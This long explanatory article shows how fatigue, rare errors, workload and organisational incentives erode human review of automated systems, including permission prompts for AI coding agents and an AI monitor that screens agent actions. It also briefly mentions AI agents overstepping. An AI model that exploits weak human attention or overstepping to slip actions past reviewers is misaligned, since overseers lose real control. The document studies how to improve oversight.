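# How fatigue, time pressure and organisational pressure weaken human oversight of automated systems

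## What human oversight is and what it requires of people

Human oversight means that a person monitors an automated system or checks its outputs, with the power to correct or stop it. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require it for high-risk systems, and companies offer it as an assurance that a machine does not make the final decision. How much it protects people depends on which errors the overseers catch, and that depends on how rested they are, how many cases are waiting, how long they may spend on each, and what consequences they face for objecting.

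A person can be assigned to oversee an automated system and have no realistic chance of catching its mistakes. In the autumn of 2021, the physician Nick van Terheyden had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay for it in a letter signed by one of its medical directors. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that the same director had signed roughly 60,000 denials in one month. Software flagged mismatches between diagnosis and test, and former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. Over two months, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Reviewing 60,000 claims at five minutes each would take 5,000 hours, and a month has fewer than 750. Seven months after van Terheyden's test, an outside doctor read his record and found the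 test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*, a federal judge let part of a proposed class action go ahead in March 2025. The courts have not settled the matter, and the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), dated 24 August, shows that they were still taking depositions.

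*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one natural person, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that oversight is deliberate, so somebody has to assign the role and train people for it. It judges the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a signature is weak evidence that oversight was effective. A reviewer checks outputs case by case, while an operator watches a running system and must step in when it fails. An override is a decision by either of them to reject, change or stop what the system proposes or does.

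### Four forms of the work

The most familiar form of oversight is approval before action, in which nothing takes effect until a reviewer consents. Cigna's denials officially worked this way. Many AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps, also pause to ask their user's permission. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual name for this, a human "in the loop", and contrasts it with a human "on the loop", who lets the system run and intervenes on exceptions. An operator watching over a fleet of driverless cars is on the loop.

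Sometimes the operator has to take over the task because the system has failed or reached the limits of what it can do. Gaube and colleagues call this handover. It demands more of operators than watching does, because they must already understand the situation when they take control.

Reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards removes the time pressure. A senior radiologist who audits some of last month's AI-assisted diagnoses is too late to prevent errors in them, but may notice that the system performs worse for one group of patients, which no single scan would reveal. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, includes a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg lists checking selected samples as one form of human involvement. She notes that the AI Act uses "human oversight" in a narrower sense, for oversight that has to happen while the system is in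 use.

### Four conditions, and what weakens them

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and identify four conditions a person must meet to do this reliably. The person needs causal power, which means being able to take an action that would make a difference. They also need epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the system and the situation to see the risk and choose the right action. Self-control means being able to decide on that action and carry it through, and fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. An overseer who lacks any one of these is ineffective, though each comes in degrees, and overseeing a factory robot requires different powers than overseeing an admissions tool.

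Fatigue most directly weakens self-control. A severely sleep-deprived person may know exactly what to look for and still fail to keep looking. Sterz and colleagues also identify exhaustion as a threat to access and intentions. A heavy workload and short deadlines reduce access because people don't have time to read the information available to them. An extremely short deadline also removes causal power, as when the override button works for only a split second.

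Targets and blame affect overseers' intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must pick the best candidates and also guard against unfairness, but can remedy unfairness only by interviewing people who look weaker on paper. It is less clear whether such pressure also removes the power to intervene. Sterz and colleagues treat an unattractive option as a real one, so on their account a reviewer who could override the system but dreads the consequences still has causal power. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, treats the same fear as a lack of authority in practice. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because a better stop button does not help a reviewer who is afraid to use the existing one.

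This scheme classifies causes without measuring them, but it helps diagnose failures. Cigna's denials seem to be mainly a failure of access. The doctors signed without the file in front of them, so being better rested would not have helped.

### Telling the pressures apart

Fatigue is a decline in a person's attention and judgement after too little sleep, long hours or long monotony. On 30 June 2014, the skipper of the Norwegian workboat *Nora Victoria* set the autopilot less than 15 minutes after leaving the quay, sat down and fell asleep. The boat ran aground on the island of Finnøy, according to Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on marine accident with Nora Victoria* (2015).

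Workload is the amount a person has to check in a given period. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how an AI agent's reasoning, plans, tool choices and drafts may reach its supervisor faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Time pressure is having too little time for a single decision. It can affect a rested person with no other work, for example when a warning leaves an operator only a few seconds to react.

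Procedural momentum is the tendency of a process to continue because someone must explicitly act and justify stopping it, but not continuing it. This happens, for example, when a reviewer must file a report after every override but not after an approval. Organisational pressure comes from targets, deadlines, pay, staffing and expected blame that make some review decisions worse for the reviewer than others. Cigna, for example, sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard that showed how fast they had cleared cases. Either can occur without the other. The reporting rule would create momentum even in an office without targets, and the scorecard would create organisational pressure even if approving and refusing took the same number of clicks.

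Fatigue, time pressure and organisational pressure need different remedies. Sleep relieves fatigue but does not reduce the number of cases waiting. Adding a second reviewer halves the workload but does not give either reviewer more time to respond to a three-second warning. Neither change makes it safer for a reviewer to make an unwelcome override.

### What a reviewer sees and when a reviewer objects

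All five pressures can lower the detection rate, the share of the system's real errors that the person catches, but they may do so in different ways. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, provides a way to measure these differences. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply the theory to people who oversee AI.

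Each case ends in one of four ways. The reviewer objects to a real error (a hit) or lets it through (a miss), and objects to a correct output (a false alarm) or rightly lets it pass (a correct rejection, since the reviewer has rejected the idea that something is wrong). Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The decision threshold, or criterion, written c, measures how much evidence of an error the reviewer wants before objecting. Both follow from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

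d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose, for illustration, that a system produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and three reviewers check them all.

| Reviewer | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested and unhurried | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
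| Tired | 60 | 40 | 131 | 769 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Pressured | 60 | 40 | 12 | 888 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The tired reviewer and the pressured reviewer both detect 60% of errors. The tired reviewer is less able to tell errors from sound outputs, and so misses errors while also objecting to many correct ones. The pressured reviewer can tell them apart as well as the rested reviewer but demands more proof before objecting. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) argue that the detection rate alone cannot separate these two problems, because lost sensitivity raises false alarms, while a stricter threshold lowers them. Other simple measures also mislead. A manager who looked only at the share of objections that were justified would rank the pressured reviewer first, with 83% of 72 objections justified, against 64% for the rested reviewer.

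A capable reviewer may hold back an objection because the evidence of an error is too weak to justify it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold, a ratio called β\*. Objecting is worthwhile only when the evidence is at least β\* times as likely if the output is wrong as if it is right.

β\* = [P(correct) ÷ P(error)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) ÷ (V_H + C_M)]

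V stands for the value of a correct rejection or a hit, and C for the cost of a false alarm or a miss. With 900 correct outputs to 100 wrong ones, the first bracket equals 9. The second depends on who bears the costs. In the standard version of the theory, a reviewer's actual ratio is e raised to the power c × d′, or about 2.7 for the rested reviewer in the table and 11 for the pressured one. Dividing each ratio by 9 gives the value of the second bracket implied by that reviewer's behaviour. The rested reviewer behaves as if missing an error mattered about three times as much as a needless objection, while the pressured reviewer behaves as if the needless objection mattered slightly more. The pressured reviewer is responding sensibly to their own incentives if an override means writing a report, while a miss comes to light months later or never.

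In *Sleep Deprivation Impairs Object-Selective Attention*, 23 people looked for faces or houses in images, once rested and once sleep-deprived. Without sleep, their hit rate fell from 91% to 75%, while false alarms rose only from 4.1% to 5.0%. Calculated from these averages, sensitivity (d′) fell from about 3.1 to 2.3 and the threshold for reporting a target (c) rose from 0.2 to 0.5, so tired participants apparently also became more reluctant to respond. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of research on long watches, reports an argument that much of the decline during a watch comes from a stricter threshold, as motivation and effort wane, rather than from a true loss of sensitivity.

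Thresholds also shift in people who are not tired. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, professional screeners reported targets on less evidence when instructed to. Their sensitivity, measured by d′, also fell, but a measure that allows for unequal variation between images with and without targets stayed steady. A small change in d′ is therefore weak evidence that someone sees less. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes miss rates that rise from 10% to 30 or 40% when targets become rare, mainly because searchers want more evidence before they report one. A reviewer of a very accurate system also looks for rare targets, since the system makes few errors. There is less evidence that blame raises reviewers' thresholds too. Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to report every override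 could plausibly deter reviewers from overriding, but they did not test this.

### Automation bias

Reviewers may also show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or its silence, instead of checking for themselves. An operator may, for example, take the absence of an alarm as proof that all is well. Sterz and colleagues expect this bias most with reliable systems, where it is often rational to turn one's attention elsewhere and where a long run without mishap can lead to what earlier researchers called "learned carelessness".

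Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by automated advice. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy dropped significantly, whatever their experience. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) examines how AI advice affects judgement. In its experiment, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some without help and others with various kinds of AI assistance that was right 70% of the time. Recommendations did not significantly change accuracy or sensitivity, but participants who received them needed less evidence to say a theme was present. This threshold, called the criterion, fell by 0.19 with a recommendation alone and by 0.34 when an explanation was added. People who knew more about the task were better at telling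 whether the theme was present, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold. The word task is very different from radiology, but an employer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the shift.

### The tasks that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the tasks they do worst. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate everything they know how to automate. Operators must then watch for rare failures and take over when one occurs.

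Taking over from an automated system requires practised skill and an up-to-date understanding of the process, and automation erodes both. Skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent months watching may be a beginner at the controls when the plant is behaving abnormally and controlling it takes more skill than usual. Understanding what the process is doing also takes time. Operators of manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who must take over immediately has to act on minimal information.

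People are also poorly suited to monitoring. Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated observers cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Monitoring also poses a logical problem. A company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that its decisions are correct, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and if the company installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, even that judgement may be unreliable.

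Bainbridge's paper draws on control rooms and other people's experiments, and it does not show that oversight always fails. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators identified automated errors. Bainbridge also proposed remedies, including automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and a short period of manual control in each shift. She noted that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

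In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because extended use of a system wears down the skills needed to check it. They also describe approval fatigue, in which people who have seen many harmless requests gradually start approving new ones without reading them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) warns that a user may keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details that need human judgement. The session log would still show that the user approved every step.

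## Fatigue and attention that fades during a shift

An overseer may stop catching errors because they are short of sleep, have watched a screen too long without a break, or have approved so many harmless requests that another one no longer prompts a check. People call all of these fatigue, but they build up in different ways. Sleep loss accumulates over days. The vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare events the longer they monitor, can set in within half an hour, even in someone who slept well. Habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring without consequence, depends on how many requests a person has seen.

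### Sleep loss and the body clock

Someone who needs eight hours of sleep but gets six for five nights in a row has a sleep debt of ten hours. To measure the effects of such a debt, researchers allowed healthy adults eight, six or four hours in bed for 14 nights, and in a parallel experiment kept people awake for three nights, with 48 participants in all. Those allowed six hours or less got steadily worse at every task, until some performed as badly as people who had gone two nights without sleep. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first and then barely changed, so they were largely unaware of the decline.

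In *Behavioral and Physiological Consequences of Sleep Restriction*, Banks and Dinges list lapses of attention, slower working memory and perseveration (returning repeatedly to the same thought) among the effects of short sleep. An operator can miss a warning during a lapse, or see the warning but hold on to a wrong explanation of it because of perseveration.

Alertness also follows the body clock and is usually lowest in the early hours of the morning, so night work is hard even for people who have slept enough. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) cites research in which radiologists took markedly longer over images and became less accurate after overnight shifts. That finding combines the effects of the time of day and the number of hours awake, which are nearly always mixed together in night shifts. Short breaks can ease accumulated tiredness,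 but full recovery requires sleep.

### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a unit after maintenance. For three hours they fed liquid into a tower without taking any out, until it overflowed and the vapour ignited. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the operator at the control board had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. He slept five to six hours a night, about an hour and a half less than usual. The investigators multiplied that shortfall by 29 to get a sleep debt of 43.5 hours. He rarely took a scheduled break and ate his meals in front of the board. His colleagues had worked 31, 33 and 37 consecutive days.

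The U.S. Chemical Safety Board examined whether the conditions for fatigue were present, and then whether fatigue had affected what people did. The work schedules clearly show that the conditions were present, though the sleep figures come from the operator's own account. The effect on people's actions had to be inferred. Pressure in the tower spiked several times, and each time the crew relieved it without working out why it kept rising. The Board identified this as cognitive fixation, a typical effect of fatigue, and concluded that fatigue likely contributed to the accident.

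Other explanations fit the same behaviour. Instruments had malfunctioned, the display was poor, and BP had not trained board operators in the dangers of overfilling a tower. An experienced supervisor who telephoned from outside the unit shortly after one o'clock also concentrated on the pressure and suggested that the crew open a bypass valve. The crew's tiredness cannot fully account for a mistake that someone outside the crew also made. Texas City is good evidence that an employer can let extreme fatigue build up among the people watching a dangerous process, but weaker evidence of how much difference rested operators would have made.

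BP had no fatigue policy, and its union contract set a minimum number of weekly hours but no maximum. The industry later wrote a standard that told workers to report when they were too tired to work safely. *Fatigue Risk Management Systems* (2013), a draft evaluation of that standard by U.S. Chemical Safety Board staff, objected that people judge their own fatigue very poorly, as the sleep experiments had shown. It also objected that the standard allowed 14 consecutive 12-hour days during shutdowns, including planned ones.

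### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. They were trained and had good reason to pay attention, yet they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He built a clock whose hand moved in regular steps but occasionally jumped two at once, and asked observers to watch it for two hours and report the double jumps. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour, then declined more slowly. In later experiments with other tasks, the decline was typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15.

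*The vigilance decrement* (2025) recounts that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline by giving observers a half-hour break, interrupting them by telephone or telling them how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. An employer who responds to missed alarms by reminding staff to stay alert is therefore relying on a measure that failed in Mackworth's laboratory.

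Psychologists still disagree about what changes in the observer. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers were demanding more evidence before reporting a target, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor concluded that they were losing sensitivity. A common explanation for both results is that observers come to demand more evidence when events are slow and lose sensitivity when events are fast. Recent critics doubt that sensitivity falls, partly because many vigilance experiments produce so few false alarms that sensitivity is hard to estimate.

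A third, simpler explanation is that the observer stops attending for a while, by looking away, daydreaming or dozing. During that time there are no hits and no false alarms, so the usual calculation gives a lower sensitivity and a stricter threshold. An employer would want to know which explanation is right, because a clearer display may help someone who cannot tell a fault from normal running but does little for someone who isn't paying attention.

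### Too little to do

Monitoring can fail because there is too much to take in or because almost nothing happens. Experiments that varied the load gave conflicting results. In one, people watched three displays at once, and detection began to fall from the first signal. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours, and detection declined little or not at all, although they missed signals throughout. Later work suggested that a modest increase in mental demand helps, but that anything beyond a fairly low level brings the decline back. *Vigilance and Target Detection* treats the conflict as unresolved.

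An operator who watches a reliable automated system is usually at the idle end of this range. Sharpe and colleagues agree with Bainbridge about this work, calling it "perhaps the worst possible fit" for human attention. Giving operators more to do could therefore improve their monitoring, up to a point, but it conflicts with the aim of an employer who bought the system to reduce the work.

### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

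Even when wide awake, reviewers are more likely to miss a system's errors if it rarely makes them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for targets and varied how often a target was present. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Radiologists, airport screeners and drivers also miss more when targets are rare, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the problem as stubborn.

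Across 62 comparisons from 29 publications, Caruso and colleagues found that the decision threshold rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in sensitivity. The true effect may be smaller, because small studies reported the biggest shifts, which often happens when journals don't publish weak results. The shift was also larger when participants learned after each image whether they had been right. Few reviewers of AI systems get such feedback, so the effect may be smaller for them than in the laboratory. But it could also be larger, because most of the experiments used targets in 2 to 5% of images, and a very good automated system may make errors far less often than that.

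This shift in threshold is a reasonable response to the odds. The rested reviewer in the earlier example caught 80 of the 100 errors among 1,000 outputs. Suppose a better system makes only 10 errors in 1,000, which raises the ratio of correct to wrong outputs from 9 to 99. If the reviewer is still as good at telling errors from correct outputs and weighs misses against false alarms as before, the best threshold β\* becomes 11 times as high. Measured as c, it rises from 0.4 to about 1.4, and a reviewer who adjusts fully to the new odds catches about 45% of errors instead of 80%.

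The better system is still safer, because between five and six errors get through instead of 20. But the people checking its output now catch less than half of its errors. A company that multiplied the new system's error rate by the old miss rate would expect two errors to get through, when the actual number is nearly three times that.

### Approval fatigue

When an AI agent asks permission before each action, its user has to catch rare errors in a long run of near-identical requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published by the AI company Anthropic in August 2026, describes an experiment on how well people do this. Until then, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had by default asked users to approve commands one at a time.

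Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the request.

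The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated check, in which another AI model screens each action, blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 that the check had allowed, so adding their decisions would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline explains little of the overall failure, because testers missed most of the commands even early on, before the session could have tired them much. If every tester had performed at the early rate, they would have caught about 179 commands, 36 more than they did, and still let about 874 through.

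Some testers may have already had the habit from approving thousands of similar requests in earlier work. Others may have correctly decided that nothing in a test environment could do any harm. Anthropic did not report how often testers refused harmless requests, so their sensitivity is unknown. If they refused 3% of them, the overall refusal rate among Claude Code's ordinary users, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their c about 1.5. We would expect people who mostly aren't reading the requests to have few hits and few false alarms.

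The decline calls for some caution because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people and do not follow anyone through a session. Anthropic did not report whether it randomised the command's position or how many testers were in the late group. If the position depended on how a session unfolded, the late group may have contained more people who click quickly, since they get through more requests. The group's low detection rate would then partly reflect who was in it. Placing the command at random within sessions of fixed length would remove this possible bias.

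Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment to explain why the automated check would become the default for most subscribers, and it advertised that business customers who used the check completed about 25% more code submissions. Its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* was more cautious. It reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the company's agent had overstepped, and called the check "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes systems. That miss rate is close to the 11% in the experiment, which makes the figure for the automated check fairly believable. The human figure is less certain because the people in the experiment had nothing of their own at risk.

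Data from ordinary use are consistent with the experiment's finding but don't prove it. Users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. Nearly all the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is not a fault in itself. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, which is more informative because it shows that the same population does object when given something substantial to read at a point where its opinion matters. However, users may object to plans on grounds of taste as well as safety, so the two rates do not measure the same kind of vigilance.

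Many users avoid the requests. By June 2026, 62% had at some point switched them off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks disabled. Mitchell and colleagues, who work outside Anthropic, quote developers who find the approval loop "stultifying". It is less clear how to reverse the habit than how to recover from sleep loss or a long watch. A break restores attention, but the requests still look alike afterwards. Fewer and more informative requests seem more likely to help, and the plan figures offer some support for this.

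### Errors that nothing flags

The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had a better opportunity to catch problems than Anthropic's testers, and they caught them more often. Thirty-six people who knew Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic test in two, and contained a silent defect, an error that passed the test, in the other two. The researchers had told everyone that the test covered only basic functions, but participants still fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%).

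Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 cases the checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to review its own work. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Running the example could miss this defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the code's defect but did not recognise it.

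Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence four or five out of five. Time was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes for the defects they caught and 5.8 minutes for those they missed. The researchers also recorded eye movements, heart rate and breathing. Eye movements did not reliably predict who would find a defect, and heart rate and breathing did not differ between success and failure. These results count against using sensors to check that people are paying attention.

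Detection rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, even as participants' bodily arousal gradually declined, which suggests that tiredness was not the main problem. Between the two rounds, participants had seen which of their solutions had failed, and several said that this made them more suspicious. Like Mackworth's observers, they improved once they had information about their own performance, though practice may also have helped.

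A visible failure seemed to have a similar but short-lived effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had failed the test, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people encountered those 11 defects, so the result is suggestive at best. The size of the effect also depended on which defects the researchers chose, since participants fixed 75% of one kind and 8% of another.

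### Does the laboratory predict skilled work?

Most of this evidence comes from volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks with nothing at stake. The best-known field study of tired decision-makers, published in 2011 by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso, covered 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of each session to almost zero at the end, and returned to about 65% after a food break. Many people took this as proof that hungry or tired judges fall back on refusal, the easier decision.

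Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the cases were not heard in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last before a break, and they lose more often whatever the time of day. Danziger and his co-authors answered that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation. In 2016, Andreas Glöckner objected that favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will produce some of the same decline without being tired. His simulations suggested that the original estimate was too large. The study may have detected some fatigue, but it cannot show how much. An employer who compares reviewers' decisions by time of day will have the same problem unless the order of cases is random.

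A much larger study addressed that difficulty. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed the mammograms of more than a million women in England, read by 360 experts. Two experts examined each woman's images, and in half of the underlying trial they read the batch in opposite orders. A change that appeared in both orders could not be caused by difficult cases clustering at one end of the batch.

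The experts showed no vigilance decrement. Their cancer detection rate stayed level across as many as 200 women's mammograms read without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. The experts seem to have raised their threshold for recalling women as they went on, and within the range they were using, this reduced false alarms without causing them to miss more cancers. A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists found a similar fall in false alarms, but also a small fall in cancers detected, about 5% over the first 100 cases, so a rising threshold can evidently do slight harm in some programmes.

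Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest why these experts did better than Mackworth's observers. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it, whereas a double jump of the clock hand is over in a moment. The experts also set their own pace and chose when to take breaks. Because they could stop when they felt their attention slipping, few would have had to carry on, which limits what the data can show about people who must. The study also measured time since the last break but not sleep, so its results don't show how well someone would perform on a twenty-ninth consecutive shift.

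Sharpe and colleagues take the opposite view of the field evidence. They cite a review that found performance declining within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work. The effects were often very large, with a partial eta squared above 0.70. They interpret this as time on task explaining most of the variation in performance, which overstates the result because partial eta squared leaves out variation due to other factors, such as lasting differences between people. They accept that experience and task structure affect the size of the decline, and their claim is strongest for passive, prolonged watching for rare events.

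The two sides largely agree on that narrower claim. A reviewer whose cases wait in a queue has much of the protection that the mammogram readers had, provided that nobody else sets the pace. An operator watching a fleet of driverless cars has almost none of it, because warnings arrive unpredictably and may not last. Sharpe and colleagues add that AI tools are moving radiologists from searching images to checking what an algorithm has found, so the results from England, which date from screening in 2012 and 2013, may not describe their work for much longer.

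## Workload: how many cases one person can check

Reviewers can set their own pace, as the mammogram readers did, only while cases arrive more slowly than the reviewers can check them. When cases arrive faster, they wait longer, get less time each or go through unchecked. Review capacity is the number of cases a person or team can check to a stated standard in a given time. The definition needs a standard because almost anyone can approve 400 cases a day without checking them properly.

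### Why delays grow so quickly

The arrival rate, λ, is the average number of cases that come in per unit of time. The review time, S, is how long the reviewer spends on a case, and E[S] is its average. Utilisation, ρ = λE[S], is the share of the reviewer's available time that incoming cases take up. A reviewer who has 400 minutes a day for review and receives 40 cases, averaging eight minutes each, has a utilisation of 80%.

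That seems to leave plenty of slack, but cases still have to wait because they arrive irregularly. Several may come in together, a long case holds up everything behind it, and the reviewer cannot save an idle half hour for later. For one reviewer and cases that arrive at random, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the average wait before review begins:

W = [ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²) ÷ 2] × E[S]

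In words, the average wait is the product of a congestion factor, a variability factor and the average review time. c² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean. It is 0 if every case takes equally long, and around 1 if most are short and a few are very long.

Delay climbs steeply because the congestion factor divides by 1 − ρ, the share of the reviewer's time that is free. With c² set to 1, each case waits 32 minutes on average when the reviewer receives 40 a day, 72 minutes at 45, and 392 minutes, almost a full working day, at 49. At 50 cases, utilisation reaches 100% and the backlog grows without limit. An employer who plans to fill every minute of a reviewer's day should therefore expect a backlog and pressure to check faster.

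### Shorter checks let more errors through

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, built a mathematical model of a team that checks work drafted by AI. They assume that the chance of an error remaining after r minutes of review is

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−kr)

An output has a probability p₀ of being wrong before review, and a probability p∞ of still being wrong however long the reviewer checks it. The reviewer's skill, k, determines how quickly checking removes the errors that can be caught. The reviewer catches fewer errors in each minute than in the one before.

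Suppose, using values invented for illustration, that p₀ is 10%, p∞ is 1%, k is 0.3 per minute, and the reviewer always works 400 minutes a day.

| Cases a day | Minutes per case | Errors before review | Errors let through | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 5 | 0.9 | 82% |
| 100 | 4 | 10 | 3.7 | 63% |
| 200 | 2 | 20 | 12 | 41% |
| 400 | 1 | 40 | 31 | 23% |

With eight times as many cases, the reviewer misses 34 times as many errors, because there are more to find and the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. If the employer allows at most 2% of outputs to contain an error after review, this reviewer can check about 50 cases a day. If the employer allows 4%, the reviewer can check about 100.

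The formula probably overestimates the value of very short reviews, because it counts even the first few seconds as useful. A reviewer who needs a minute to open a file and understand it would catch nothing at 400 cases a day. The formula also keeps k constant, although attention can fade over a long run of similar cases.

Errors that a checker misses can come back as complaints, corrections or repairs. In Bartolucci and Vivo's main numerical example, doing a task by hand takes an hour on average and varies little. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts return for repairs that average about 2 hours 20 minutes. Using AI therefore takes an average of 51 minutes of human time per task, 15% less than doing it by hand. Yet when one task arrives every two hours, the average wait rises from 33 minutes to 42, because an occasional long repair holds up the tasks behind it. Waits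 are shorter with AI only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, which keeps the team busy enough for the time saved to outweigh the added variability.

With the same repair time, the illustrative reviewer's 50 careful reviews create about two hours of later work, while 400 one-minute reviews create about 72 hours, or nearly 11 working days. A manager who counts only cleared cases would see an eightfold improvement. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that when customers or another department do the repairs, the AI route also appears to take less time than it really does, because nobody adds those hours to the review team's total.

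AI drafting helps an overloaded team only if review time plus expected repair time is less than the time the task takes by hand. Even then, the team may have to use it for a large share of its tasks. With the figures above and 1.1 tasks arriving an hour, the backlog would keep growing if the team did every task by hand, and would stop growing only if the team used AI drafting for at least 61% of tasks.

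### When passing a case unread is rational

Reviewers rarely give every case the same time. They glance at it, judge how risky it looks and decide whether to read it properly. Let π be the reviewer's estimate, after that glance, of the chance that the draft is wrong. Let K be the cost of an escaped error and θ the cost of a unit of the reviewer's time, including the delay to every case behind this one. In this part of the model, the first moments of checking reduce the expected loss at a rate of kKπ and cost θ, so checking is worthwhile only when π is above

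π* = θ ÷ (kK)

Above the threshold, the best review time is (1 ÷ k) × ln(π ÷ π*), which grows slowly with risk. A longer queue raises both θ and the threshold, because each minute of checking delays more work. More drafts then go through unread, and the others get less time. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's simulations, drafts arrived at the same rate but risky ones became more common, and the threshold rose from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a 30% chance of being wrong would be checked before the change but not after it.

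This threshold determines whether a reviewer checks a case at all, whereas the criterion c determines whether they object. Even an expert will miss the errors in cases they don't check. Reminding reviewers to be careful changes the calculation only if it changes k, K or θ. The choice is rational only for whoever bears the costs in the formula. If harm to customers has little consequence for the team, K is too low and the team will check too little, even without a queue.

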